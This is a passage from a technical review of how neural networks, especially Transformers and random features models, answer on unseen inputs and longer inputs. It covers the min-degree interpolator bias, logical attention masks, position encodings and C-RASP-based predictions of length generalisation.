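If voter 3 votes +1, this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If voter 3 votes −1, it is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. In the second case, changing one of the first two votes from +1 to −1 lowers the output from +1 to −1, so changing the other as well lowers it by another 2, to −3.

So the min-degree answer is right when the effects of the first two votes add up. Suppose voter 3 only decides whose vote counts, choosing voter 1 with +1 and voter 2 with −1. This rule is (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2. It contains no product with both x₁ and x₂, so it is its own min-degree interpolator, and a learner with this prior would correctly answer −1 on both missing inputs. The training data cannot show whether the effects of the two votes add up, because checking this takes all four combinations of those votes and only three occur.

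Two-bit parity, x₁x₂ (the logical operation XOR), is a simpler target with the same gap. With (−1, −1) missing, the min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It outputs −3 on the missing input, where the correct answer is +1, so the squared error is 16. A learner that answered 0 there would have a squared error of 1.

### Why random features lead to this interpolator

A *random features model* is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Its output is

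f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where N is the number of hidden units, σ is a fixed non-linear function called the activation, and training changes only the aᵢ. The biases bᵢ and the entries of each wᵢ are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the total number of bits. The model is a reasonable approximation to very wide networks in which training hardly moves the hidden weights.

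Abbe and colleagues prove that if this model trains on the whole seen domain, starting from a = 0, its output approaches the min-degree interpolator as N and then d become large. They prove this by showing that high-degree products are hard for the model to represent.

The argument starts from gradient descent's implicit bias towards the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This bias arises because each update is a combination of the training inputs' feature values, so the weights never acquire a component that has no effect on the training outputs. Pushkin and colleagues note that the same holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few training inputs at a time. The next step is to find which interpolator the model can produce with the smallest weights.

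That depends on how strongly each product of bits is present in the random features. For the activation σ(z) = (1 + z)², expanding (1 + b + w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d)² gives xᵢ the coefficient 2wᵢ(1 + b) and xᵢxⱼ the coefficient 2wᵢwⱼ. A squared random weight averages 1/d, so the squared coefficients average about 4/d for xᵢ and 4/d² for xᵢxⱼ, compared with about 4 for the constant term. Each additional bit in a product adds another random weight, and so another factor of 1/d. For suitable activations in general, the squared coefficient of a product of k bits averages order d^(−k).

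Half of that claim follows from counting. There are roughly d^k/k! products of k bits, and by symmetry they all have the same average squared strength in a feature. These strengths sum to at most the feature's average squared output, which stays bounded as d grows, so each is at most of order d^(−k).

Different products also don't interfere with each other. A random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, and reversing its sign reverses the strength of every product that contains its bit while leaving the other products alone. Correlations between different products therefore cancel on average. With very many features, the smallest sum of squared aᵢ that produces a function g is then

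Σ ĝ(T)² / s(T),

where ĝ(T) is the weight of product T in g and s(T) is its average squared strength in the features. A unit of squared weight at degree k costs about d^k.

In the voting example with 100 bits, 97 of them irrelevant, dropping the term −x₁x₂x₃/2 reduces the penalty by about 100³/4 = 250,000, ignoring constant factors. The min-degree interpolator has an extra 1/2 of squared weight at degree 2 and an extra 3/4 at degree 1, which add about 5,000 and 75. As d grows, a reduction at a high degree outweighs any fixed amount of extra weight at lower degrees, so we can find the interpolator with the smallest penalty by comparing degree profiles, starting with the highest degree. Products that involve irrelevant bits only add to the penalty. Averaging an interpolator over those bits removes such products, and the result still fits the training data because whether an input can occur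 in training depends only on the relevant bits.

With a finite number of bits, some of the high-degree term survives. For two-bit parity, the interpolators that use only the relevant bits are

(1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + αx₁x₂,

where α is the *leakage*, the weight left on the term that the min-degree interpolator drops. With the approximate strengths found above for (1 + z)², the cost is proportional to (1 − α)²(2d + 1) + α²d². It is smallest when α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)², which is about 12% for 15 bits and 5% for 40.

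The theorem requires the target to depend on a fixed number of bits as d grows, and the missing patterns to involve only those bits. The activation must also give each product of m bits, for m up to that number, its full strength of d^(−m). The function (1 + z)^k does so for products of up to k bits, but z² does not. Under z², the weight of xᵢ is 2bwᵢ, whose average square is 4/d², the same as for xᵢxⱼ, so single bits have no advantage over pairs. The common activation ReLU, which outputs the larger of z and 0, meets the condition only for some degrees. The preference for products of fewer bits can also fade if there are hardly any irrelevant bits. The cancellation between products depends on the inputs being ±1, and Pushkin and colleagues say the argument breaks down for other kinds of input because this cancellation fails.

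### Experiments with fifteen bits

The theorem doesn't cover networks whose hidden weights change in training, so Abbe and colleagues tested those networks experimentally. They used inputs of 15 bits, few enough to train on every seen input. After training, they computed the weight of each product in the function the network had learned by averaging over all 32,768 possible inputs. They ran each experiment ten times and reported averages.

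They compared four models. The first was an encoder-only Transformer with 12 layers. A Transformer processes its input as a sequence of positions (here, one for each bit) and repeatedly mixes information between them. In an encoder-only Transformer, every position can draw on every other one. The second model was a random features model with 8,192 features, using ReLU in these runs. The third was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary fully connected network, with four hidden layers. The fourth was a mean-field network with a single hidden layer of 65,536 units, whose outputs are averaged. This scaling makes the hidden weights move substantially in training, unlike those of a random features model.

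One target was two-bit parity without (−1, −1). The Transformer and the random features model both learned functions very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1. Another target was

x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁,

without the inputs for which x₁x₂x₃ = −1, which are half of all inputs. On the seen half, x₁x₂x₃ = 1, so each bit equals the product of the other two and the min-degree interpolator is x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂. On the unseen half, each bit equals minus the product of the other two. The min-degree answer is therefore the exact negative of the correct one on every unseen input. Its error on the unseen is 4 × (1² + 1.25² + 1.5²) = 19.25, four times that of a learner that always answers 0. Here too, the Transformer and the random features model ended very close to the min-degree interpolator.

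In both cases, the MLP and the mean-field network learned leaky versions, in which the low-degree terms dominated but the original products kept a noticeable weight. Leakage brings the answers nearer to the truth, but only large leakage corrects their sign. On two-bit parity, the output on the missing input is −3 + 4α, where α is the weight on the original product, so it becomes positive only when α exceeds 3/4. On the three-term target, if all three terms leak equally, the output is (2α − 1) times the truth, so the sign is wrong on every unseen input until α exceeds 1/2.

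Larger learning rates, meaning larger training steps, also produced more leakage when Abbe and colleagues varied the rate for the MLP on two-bit parity. They could not train the model at rates above 0.2, and α stayed below 0.5 at every rate that worked. In the main experiments, they chose moderate rates to keep training stable.

They then repeated the parity experiment with 40 bits, training on a sample of the seen domain. The random features model's leakage fell, as the theorem predicts, while the other three models' leakage hardly changed. A network that learns its own features can learn which bits matter, so extra irrelevant bits should make little difference. This suggests that the Transformer and the MLP favour low degree for a reason other than the d^k scaling in the theorem, at least in this range.

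The results were similar for majority, again with 40 bits and with voters 1 and 2 never both at −1 in training. The random features model learned the min-degree interpolator, the Transformer learned it with a small leakage, and the MLP and the mean-field network had more leakage. None of the models recovered majority, even though majority treats the three voters alike and the min-degree interpolator treats voter 3 differently from the other two.

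### What is known about Transformers

For Transformers, then, the preference is an experimental finding. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) make this point in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* and offer a possible explanation based on *sharpness*, a measure of how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. For any target that is a sum of ω products of D bits each, they construct a small Transformer by hand and prove that its sharpness grows no faster than ωD³. Training tends to favour flat solutions, so this would make low-degree functions easier to reach. In their experiments, trained networks had about a hundredth of the sharpness of the hand-built Transformer.

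This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle which interpolator a Transformer learns. The ωD³ result is an upper bound for one hand-built network, so high-degree functions might have flatter implementations that nobody has found. Lintilhac and Shaikh's generalisation guarantee also applies to new inputs from the training distribution, where x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 are equally correct.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that Transformers with random parameters have a related bias, towards low sensitivity. The *sensitivity* of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped. If inputs are long enough, these Transformers always have some inputs at which no single flip changes the output. In the paper's experiments, the bias persisted after training. But flipping x₁ changes both x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1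 at every input, so this result does not distinguish between the two interpolators.

### Building the interaction into the architecture

The min-degree preference is not inevitable in a Transformer. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) change it by modifying attention. In standard attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from all positions, with weights that come from scores the network computes from the contents of each pair of positions. Ma and colleagues add log σ(M) to these scores, where M is a table with one entry for each pair of positions and σ here is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

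They fill in this table, which they call a logical mask, before training. Pairs that should interact start at +20, so the added term is almost zero. The other pairs start at −20, which reduces their attention weight by a factor of about 485 million relative to the allowed pairs. For two-bit parity, the mask lets only the two relevant bits interact. For majority, they block interactions between pairs of voters, because the min-degree interpolator relies on pairwise products. Because the three-term target is a sum of three parities, they use a different mask for each attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel). The entries of M remain trainable.

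Ma and colleagues compared this with a plain four-layer Transformer and several controls, using five runs of each. Two controls put the same pattern into the network's starting weights instead of a mask. A third used a random mask, and a fourth used the designed mask but kept it fixed. The table gives the average results on unseen inputs.

| Model | Two-bit parity, accuracy | Majority, accuracy | Three-term target, squared error |
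|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 0% | 60% | 15.0 |
| Pattern in starting weights (two methods) | 0% and 0% | 64% and 70% | 14.3 and 15.1 |
| Random mask | 0% | 60% | – |
| Designed mask, fixed | 80% | 100% | – |
| Designed mask, trainable | 100% | 100% | 5.4 |

On a cyclic target with fifteen terms, the trainable mask also raised unseen accuracy from 4% to 99%.

The random mask has as many extra parameters as the designed one and doesn't help, so the improvement comes from the information in the mask. The pattern also has to persist through training. On two-bit parity, the masked networks and those with the pattern in their starting weights began with nearly identical attention. By the tenth pass through the data, attention in the starting-weight networks had moved far from where it began, while attention in the masked ones had barely changed. Ma and colleagues trace this to the gradients.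 The gradient for a mask entry m contains the factor σ(−m), which is about two billionths when m = 20, and a blocked pair has almost no attention weight for training to adjust, so a trainable mask this strong is almost fixed.

Weaker masks work less well. With entries of ±5, the blocked pairs still get roughly 150 times less attention, yet parity accuracy on unseen inputs was 0%. It rose to 59% at ±10 and reached 100% only at ±20. For majority, accuracy on unseen inputs was already 90% at ±5 and reached 100% at ±10.

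The plain Transformer in these experiments leaked more than the one Abbe and colleagues trained. Its squared error on two-bit parity averaged 1.41 over the whole test set. The pure min-degree interpolator would have an error of 4 if all inputs counted equally, so the Transformer's leakage was about 40%. With this leakage, the output on (−1, −1) is still about −1.4, which is consistent with an accuracy of zero. The two networks differ in depth and training schedule, and the results don't isolate the cause of the difference in leakage.

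The main limitation is that designing the mask requires knowing the rule, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge as an "oracle assumption". Their results therefore show that a Transformer can keep and use a suitable prior, but leave open how to find one when the target is unknown. It is also unclear why the parity mask works as well as it does. The mask specifies which two bits should interact, but the training data already identify those bits, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 depends on the same two bits as x₁x₂. The gradient analysis explains why the mask persists, but not why a network with that mask arrives at the product.

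The three-term target shows that even a mask designed from the correct rule may not be enough. The error with the mask is 5.4, about a third of the plain Transformer's, but answering 0 on every unseen input would give a lower error of 4.8.

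## Longer inputs than any seen in training

*Length generalisation* means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training, such as adding 17-digit numbers after learning addition from numbers of up to 16 digits. Training here leaves out every input above a certain size, rather than one pattern of two bits as in the voting example. The learner's answers on those longer inputs depend heavily on what "longer" means.

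### Two ways to make parity longer

Parity is the product of bits that are each +1 or −1, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil and colleagues posed the problem of longer parities in two ways. The first is to train on strings of up to, say, 20 bits and test on strings of 30. The second is to keep the number of bits the same and limit how many of them are −1 in training. The number of −1s is a kind of length because multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so a 15-bit input with six −1s is a six-bit problem with padding.

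Limiting the number of minus signs in training inputs is a direct case of generalisation on the unseen, and Abbe and colleagues work out its min-degree interpolator exactly. Suppose training contains every d-bit input with at most r minus signs. Among any r + 1 bits, at least one is +1, so the product of the r + 1 factors (xᵢ − 1) is a vanishing polynomial. As in the voting example, this gives a rule for replacing a product of r + 1 bits with shorter products. Applying the rule repeatedly turns any target into a function of degree at most r without changing any training output.

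Only one function of degree at most r fits the data. There are 1 + d + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, r) products of at most r bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are equally many seen inputs, one for each set of positions that can hold the minus signs. Fitting the data therefore means solving as many linear equations as there are unknown weights. These equations have a solution whatever the outputs are, so the solution is unique. Every other interpolator has a higher degree, so this one is the min-degree interpolator.

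For the parity of k bits, of which s are −1, its output is

1 − 2s + 4C(s, 2) − … + (−2)^r C(s, r).

When s is at most r, this is the complete binomial expansion of (1 − 2)^s = (−1)^s, which is the correct parity. When s is larger, the expansion is missing terms. At s = r + 1 it is missing one term, so the output is off by 2^(r+1). If training inputs have at most six minus signs, the function outputs 127 for an input with seven, where the correct answer is −1.

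The smallest interesting case has k = 3 and r = 1. The formula is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which correctly gives 1 when all three bits are +1 and −1 when exactly one is −1. When two bits are −1, it gives −3 instead of +1, and when all three are −1, it gives −5 instead of −1. The squared error is 16 on each of the four unseen inputs, so the average over all eight inputs is 8.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the loss over all inputs is always more than C(k − 1, r)². The average squared difference between two functions of bits equals the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The interpolator's constant term is ±C(k − 1, r) and parity has none, so this term alone contributes C(k − 1, r)². In the small example, the constant −2 gives a bound of 4. The other four differing weights, on the three single bits and on their product, contribute 1 each and bring the loss to 8.

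Training on longer inputs doesn't necessarily reduce the bound on the loss. For 15-bit parity, the bound is 196 when training allows one minus sign, about 9 million when it allows six, and still about 1 million when it allows ten, although training then covers 94% of all inputs. A learner that always answered 0 would have a loss of 1. Using only the sign of the output doesn't help much either, because the sign is the same for every input longer than those in training, positive if r is even and negative if r is odd.

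Abbe and colleagues tested how far a real network follows this pattern by training an MLP on 15-bit parity, with training inputs limited to at most six, seven, eight, nine or ten minus signs, or with no limit. The lower the limit, the less weight the network put on the product of all 15 bits and the more it put on shorter products. This fits the leaky preference that MLPs showed on smaller targets. It supports the direction of the explanation, but not the idea that trained networks reach the enormous outputs of the pure min-degree interpolator.

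### Turning the preference into a curriculum

When long inputs are available, the same preference can speed up learning. Parity is hard to learn from uniformly random bits because no single bit, and no product of only some of the relevant bits, correlates with the output. Early in training, the network gets almost no signal about which bits matter. But if most bits are +1, each relevant bit correlates with the output, and the network can find them one by one.

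Abbe and colleagues use this in an algorithm they call Degree-Curriculum. It first trains only on samples with few minus signs. Once the loss falls below a threshold (0.001 in their experiments), it adds samples with more minus signs, and it repeats this step until it uses the whole training set. A network with a min-degree bias should learn short products first and then build longer ones from them.

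They tried the curriculum with an MLP, raising the limit on minus signs by four at a time for 16-bit parity and by one at a time for 30-bit parity. With the same samples and settings, the curriculum reduced the number of samples the MLP needed. Without it, the MLP did not learn 30-bit parity even from 100,000 samples. The gain is somewhat surprising given how few examples the early stages have, since only about 16 of 100,000 random 30-bit inputs have five or fewer minus signs. Abbe and colleagues expect the method to do better if the learner can request examples for each stage. It does not make up for a region missing from training, though, because the last stage trains on inputs of every length.

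### Positions that never vary

Adding bits at test time leads to a different failure. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a short input as a long one whose later positions all hold +1. If training inputs have up to 20 bits and test inputs have 30, the last ten bits are always +1 in training. Replacing any of these bits with the constant 1 in the learned polynomial lowers its degree and changes no training output, so the min-degree interpolator ignores all ten. It is correct only if the target ignores them too. For 30-bit parity, the interpolator is the product of the first 20 bits, which is right on exactly half of the 30-bit inputs.

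Chen and colleagues make the same point about addition. A model trained only on three-digit numbers may learn to ignore every digit after the third, and a few five-digit examples would rule that out. This is how they explain *priming*, Jelassi and colleagues' 2023 finding that including a tiny fraction of long sequences in training greatly improves length generalisation.

They also distinguish the size of a problem from the length of the string that expresses it. Without padding, "1+1234=" is a shorter string than "123+123=", even though it is a four-digit problem and the other is a three-digit one. Padding all numbers to the same width gives every string the same length, whatever the size of the problem.

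Some Transformers do not ignore a bit that never varies in training. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers with *causal* attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, on the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two always +1. When the two bits came first in the input and the first was constant, a model without position encodings put 55% of its weight on the full product. Adding position encodings reduced this to 17%. When the second bit was constant instead, the model without position encodings put almost no weight on the full product. Encoder-only Transformers put negligible weight on it wherever the bits were.

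### Sharing a rule across positions

A *position encoding* represents where each part of a Transformer's input is. An absolute encoding gives each position its own learned vector. A relative encoding depends only on the distance between two positions.

Chen and colleagues compare absolute and relative position encodings in a simplified attention model. Its output is a weighted sum of the input bits, where each bit's weight depends on its position and on where the input ends. With an absolute encoding, each pair of positions effectively has its own weight. Pairs that involve later positions never appear in training, so if the model starts near zero, their weights stay near zero. With a relative encoding, all pairs at the same distance share one weight, so what the model learns about two neighbouring bits near the start applies to neighbouring bits anywhere. Chen and colleagues prove that,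 if shared weights can express the target, the model extends to longer inputs exactly when the target needs only distances that appeared in training.

Both models still learn a kind of min-degree interpolator, but they build it from different blocks. The model with absolute encoding uses one block per pair of positions, and the model with relative encoding uses one block per distance between positions. The choice of blocks provides the prior that makes longer inputs tractable.

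Distance alone is not enough for a model to add numbers without padding. To write the third digit of the sum, the model needs the third digit of each number, and how far back those digits are depends on how long the numbers are. Chen and colleagues therefore propose an encoding called RPE-Square, which compares distances from landmarks. If the current position is three places after the "=", the relevant digits are three places after the start of the input and three places after the "+". The encoding uses attention to find the landmarks, so nobody has to specify them.

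Two experiments compared RPE-Square with an ordinary relative encoding. In the first, models learned to copy strings of one to five symbols and then had to copy strings of up to ten. Both encodings worked on the training lengths, but only RPE-Square worked on lengths six to ten. In the second, models trained on four-digit addition, with the lowest digit first, and then had to add five-digit numbers. The relative encoding failed, while RPE-Square succeeded and became nearly perfect after 200,000 training steps. One extra digit is a modest extension, however, and RPE-Square was designed to suit this format.

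Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, goes further and builds the sharing into the whole network. Each position repeatedly updates its state from its immediate neighbours using the same learned rule, and the state snaps to one of a fixed set of values so that errors don't accumulate. Wei reports 100% accuracy on million-digit additions after training on 16 digits, in a single-author preprint that needs replication. The result is at least plausible, because with a shared local rule, long additions involve no new cases. Decimal addition has only 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and all of them occur in three-digit sums.

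### Transformers and short programs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), by Hattie Zhou and colleagues, gives a rival account of which solutions Transformers learn, based on program length. It builds on RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to operations that a Transformer layer can perform. The paper defines a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectures that a Transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Under this conjecture, the Transformer learns the interpolator with the shortest program, whatever its degree.

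*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that the conjecture correctly predicts which tasks Transformers can extend to longer inputs. They succeed at counting, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. They fail at addition, parity and copying strings with repeats, for which nobody knows a RASP-L program. The copying program may work by finding the symbol it has just written and outputting the one after it, which would explain the failure on repeats, since that method is ambiguous once a symbol occurs twice. The paper also shows that addition, parity and copying can each be solved by repeating a short program for a single step as many times as the length requires. A Transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, extended further on these tasks than the standard alternatives.

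The two accounts conflict on the logical AND of all input bits. Zhou and colleagues found that Transformers learned something other than the min-degree interpolator, and they conjecture that it was the function with the shortest RASP-L program. Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case in which every input bit matters. They trained a Transformer on the parity of four bits, one of which was always +1 in training. The model nearly recovered the true parity when the input had no other bits. After they added a few irrelevant bits, it soon learned the product of the three parity bits that varied instead.

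This reply is fair for sparse targets, but accepting it means conceding a lot about length generalisation. Parity, majority and addition depend on every bit at every length, so the boundary case is the usual case for these tasks.

Others doubt that short programs tell us much about learning. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), by a group that again includes Abbe and Bengio, points out that RASP describes what a Transformer can compute. A large network with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

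### Counting programs

Later work replaced RASP-L with a more precise language, C-RASP. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, explain that C-RASP programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. They can then compare counts. This lets them express majority, which compares the number of 1s with the number of 0s, and balanced brackets of one type, where closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones and the totals must match at the end. They can't express parity, because comparing counts doesn't show whether a count is odd.

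In 2025, Huang and colleagues linked C-RASP to length generalisation with a theorem about an idealised learner. Among all Transformers that fit every input up to some length, this learner picks the one with the lowest complexity. It generalises to longer inputs on tasks that a suitable variant of C-RASP can express. The preference for low complexity is an explicit prior, but real training may not follow it.

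Experiments support the link between whether C-RASP can express a rule and whether Transformers generalise it to longer inputs. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols had to classify strings of up to 500. They succeeded on rules that C-RASP can express and failed on the others. Raising the number of training strings from 10,000 to 100,000 did not change the pattern, as one would expect if the failures came from the lack of longer strings in training rather than from too few strings.

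The theory is much weaker on how long the training inputs need to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP tasks in general. For a restricted part of the language, the required length is computable but can grow exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still calls C-RASP the most predictive account available. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) obtains guarantees for Transformers with fixed numerical precision, but the constants are too large to give realistic numbers at full precision. The learner is again idealised.

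### The October 2026 tests

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of Transformers, including C-RASP, on a common set of tasks. To test length generalisation, they trained small causal Transformers on 8,192 examples of sizes 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32, and tested them on sizes up to 256. Size means the number of bits or symbols in most tasks, the number of pairs for brackets, and the number of nodes for graphs. They combined three model sizes with nine position encodings and trained each of the 27 configurations five times.

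They rescaled accuracy for most tasks so that the best constant answer scores 0% and perfect answers score 100%. A task counts as extending if at least one trained model scores 90% or more at every size tested.

| Task | Expected from C-RASP | Result up to size 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | extends | extends |
| Majority | extends | extends |
| Parity | fails | fails |
| AND or OR of two or three fixed positions | extends | extends |
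| Parity of two or three fixed positions | extends | extends |
| Binary addition | fails | fails |
| Brackets of one type, any depth | extends | extends in one run |
| Brackets of one type, depth at most 4 | extends | fails |
| Brackets of two types, depth at most 4 | extends | fails |
| Brackets of two types, any depth | fails | fails |
| One look-up | fails | extends in 5 of 27 configurations |
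| Two or three look-ups in a chain | fails | fails |
| Three questions about edges and paths in graphs | fails | fails |

C-RASP matches 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. But performance failed to extend to longer inputs on ten of the tasks, so predicting failure every time would have matched ten outcomes, only three fewer.

The C-RASP account makes its most informative error on the look-up task, in which the model has to find the latest earlier occurrence of the final symbol and return the symbol that came after it. A C-RASP program of fixed size can't do this for inputs of every length, because it can count but can't search for matching content. Transformers can search this way, and some still succeeded on inputs eight times as long as any in training. The original RASP-L account does better here, since Zhou and colleagues include this operation in their standard library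 of short programs. But chaining two look-ups should take only a slightly longer program, and in a separate experiment at fixed sizes, small Transformers learned that task only at size 8, so having a short program is apparently not sufficient.

Altabaa and colleagues test neither RASP-L nor the min-degree preference by name, but the min-degree preference would imply a model that ignores every position after the 32nd. Suppose such a model must decide whether all 256 bits are 1. Half the test inputs contain at least one 0, which can be anywhere, so the model would be right about 58% of the time, or 17% on the rescaled measure. The models that extended to the longer inputs scored at least 90%, so they did not ignore the new positions. Zhou and colleagues had also used the AND of all bits to challenge the min-degree account.

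The tasks with two or three fixed positions don't distinguish between the accounts, because the relevant positions were always among the first 20. Longer inputs only added irrelevant bits, so ignoring the new positions was correct.

Parity is not a clean test either, because the models did not fit their training data. In the experiment at fixed sizes, they scored between 50% and 59% on their training samples at size 8, although there are only 256 possible inputs of that size. Abbe and colleagues' explanation of parity relies on a preference among interpolators, so it applies only to networks that fit the short inputs. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that these Transformers failed to do so because of an optimisation problem that earlier work had traced to parity's sensitivity to every bit.

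Changing the training signal can matter as much as changing the architecture. Small Transformers trained only on the final answer could not learn to detect whether a graph contains a given edge. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list of edges and labelled each edge as a match or not, one configuration generalised to graphs of 256 nodes.

The tasks on which learners generalised to longer inputs need little more than detecting a symbol, comparing counts, reading fixed positions or looking up one match. For each task, one short procedure works at every length, and short inputs already require all its steps. The prior that explains these successes is therefore a preference for applying the same operation at every position. A preference for low-degree functions gives the same answer only if the new positions are irrelevant or if the architecture already shares weights across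 positions, as in Chen and colleagues' relative encoding.

A Transformer does not automatically have that prior. Relative position encodings worked for the look-up task, but the task with brackets of any depth extended to longer inputs only with no position encoding, and no single encoding worked on every task. Altabaa and colleagues could identify the right choice for each task because they had the answers for long inputs. Someone with only short inputs would find that several configurations fit equally well and would have to use knowledge of the task to choose between them.

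## Inputs with more than two values

A bit has only two values, so replacing them with any other two numbers does not change the degree of a function. Recoding an input with three values can change the degree. Suppose an input x takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and we swap the codes of the last two. The new code is x′ = 1 + x/2 − 3x²/2, so a function of degree 1 in x′ has degree 2 in x. A learner that prefers low degree may therefore give different answers on the same missing region when the coding changes. Pushkin and colleagues found that random features models do so, and that under some codings the preference for low degree disappears. Chen and colleagues allow for the effect of coding on degree by defining the degree profile relative to a chosen set of building blocks.

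### The cost of a constant

If the target is f(x) = 1 and x₁ is always 1 in training, the min-degree interpolator is the constant 1, which is correct everywhere. But the function x₁ fits the training data just as well, and so does every mixture c + (1 − c)x₁. If all inputs are bits, a random features model approaches the constant 1 as the number of inputs d grows. If the other inputs take three or more real values, Pushkin and colleagues prove that a model with the activation (1 + z)² approaches 3/5 + 2x₁/5 instead. At x₁ = −2, this limit is −0.2, while the target is 1.

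The difference comes from the squared inputs. Besides the terms in single inputs and in pairs, each random feature contains the constant (1 + b)² and the sum Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². For bits, xᵢ² = 1, so this sum only adds to the constant. This makes the constant large in every feature, and the penalty for using it is about 1/4, however large d is. With more values, the squares vary from one training input to the next, and because wᵢ² is never negative, they do not cancel on average. To output a constant, the model must combine features so that the squares cancel but the constant remains.

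The penalty for this is large because (1 + b)² and Σ wᵢ² are both close to 1 in every feature when d is large. The model can use only the small difference between them, whose average square is about 6/d, so a constant of 1 has a penalty of about d/6. The penalty for x₁ is about d/4, as it is for bits. Both penalties grow at the same rate, so neither dominates. The total for c + (1 − c)x₁ is proportional to c²/6 + (1 − c)²/4, which is smallest at c = 3/5.

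In a simulation with 15 normally distributed inputs, the model learned 0.62 + 0.37x₁. The result depends on the activation. The weight on x₁ was only 0.01 with the sigmoid and 0.43 with ReLU. With (1 + z)⁴, the model learned a quadratic function, two degrees above the minimum.

### Two ways to restore the preference

One remedy is to make the random weights very small. Pushkin and colleagues keep d fixed and let the variance ε of the weights and biases go to zero, which they call the small-features regime. Each additional degree then multiplies the penalty on a function by 1/ε, so a function of degree k has a penalty on the order of ε^(−k), even when its monomials are correlated. They prove that the model approaches an interpolator of minimal degree for any real inputs, even if the target is not sparse, provided the activation is a polynomial with no zero coefficients.

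The theorem fixes the degree, but not which interpolator of that degree the model learns. If the target is x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ is always 1 in training, adding (x₁ − 1) times any linear function to the target leaves its training values unchanged and its degree at most 2. In the experiment, the trained model had minimal degree but depended on x₁, so it was wrong on the unseen domain.

Small features also restored the constant for the sigmoid and several other activations, but not for ReLU. Pushkin and colleagues suspect this is because ReLU is zero at zero, and subtracting 1 from it did restore the constant. Small weights alone also cannot help ReLU because shrinking a feature's weights and bias by the same factor shrinks its output by that factor, which leaves the minimum-norm interpolator unchanged. The learned weights on x₁ at the two scales were almost identical, 0.430 and 0.431.

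Pushkin and colleagues also explain how the two regimes are related. When a target depends on a few of many inputs, the weights on those few are small, as in the small-features regime, but the loss also penalises any variation in the output caused by the irrelevant inputs. The constant therefore incurs a large penalty, because the squares of irrelevant inputs would make the output vary.

The other remedy is to change the coding. The nth *roots of unity* are n equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. For n = 2 they are +1 and −1, so bits are a special case. Pushkin and colleagues code each of n tokens as one of these points and make the model's weights complex as well. The square of a random complex weight points in a random direction, so it averages to zero. Different monomials are then uncorrelated across the features, and the penalty on a monomial of degree k is on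 the order of d^k, just as with bits. For suitable activations, the model approaches an interpolator of minimal degree.

When x₁ is fixed and the target is 1, a random features model therefore learns the correct constant if the tokens are roots of unity, but not if they are integers and the activation is (1 + z)². The training examples are the same in both cases.

Encoding tokens as roots of unity makes the result easier to predict but does not guarantee that it is correct. Multiplying two roots of unity adds their angles, so with three tokens the target x₁x₂ represents addition modulo 3. If every training example has x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1, the min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It differs from the target by (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which has magnitude 3 on all four missing combinations. Its squared error there is 9, compared with 1 for a learner that always answers 0.

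Pushkin and colleagues leave open whether this coding has practical uses. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes a related encoding for language models, in which multiplying the codes of two numbers gives the code of their sum.

### A Transformer and a three-valued product

Pushkin and colleagues also trained a Transformer on the ordinary product x₁x₂, with 15 inputs that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In training, at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1, so five of the nine combinations of these two inputs occurred. The min-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the Transformer instead settled close to

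(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2,

which has degree 4. Both functions fit the training data. If x₁ = 1, the first becomes x₂, and so does the second, because its constants and squares cancel and leave 2x₂/2. The same holds with the two inputs exchanged. On the missing combinations they differ:

| (x₁, x₂) | Correct product | Min-degree interpolator | Rule close to the Transformer's |
|---|---|---|---|
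| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The average squared error on the unseen combinations is 6.25 for the min-degree interpolator and 1.5 for the degree-4 rule. Always answering 0 would give 0.25. The Transformer therefore came closer to the truth by departing from low degree, but it still did not learn multiplication.

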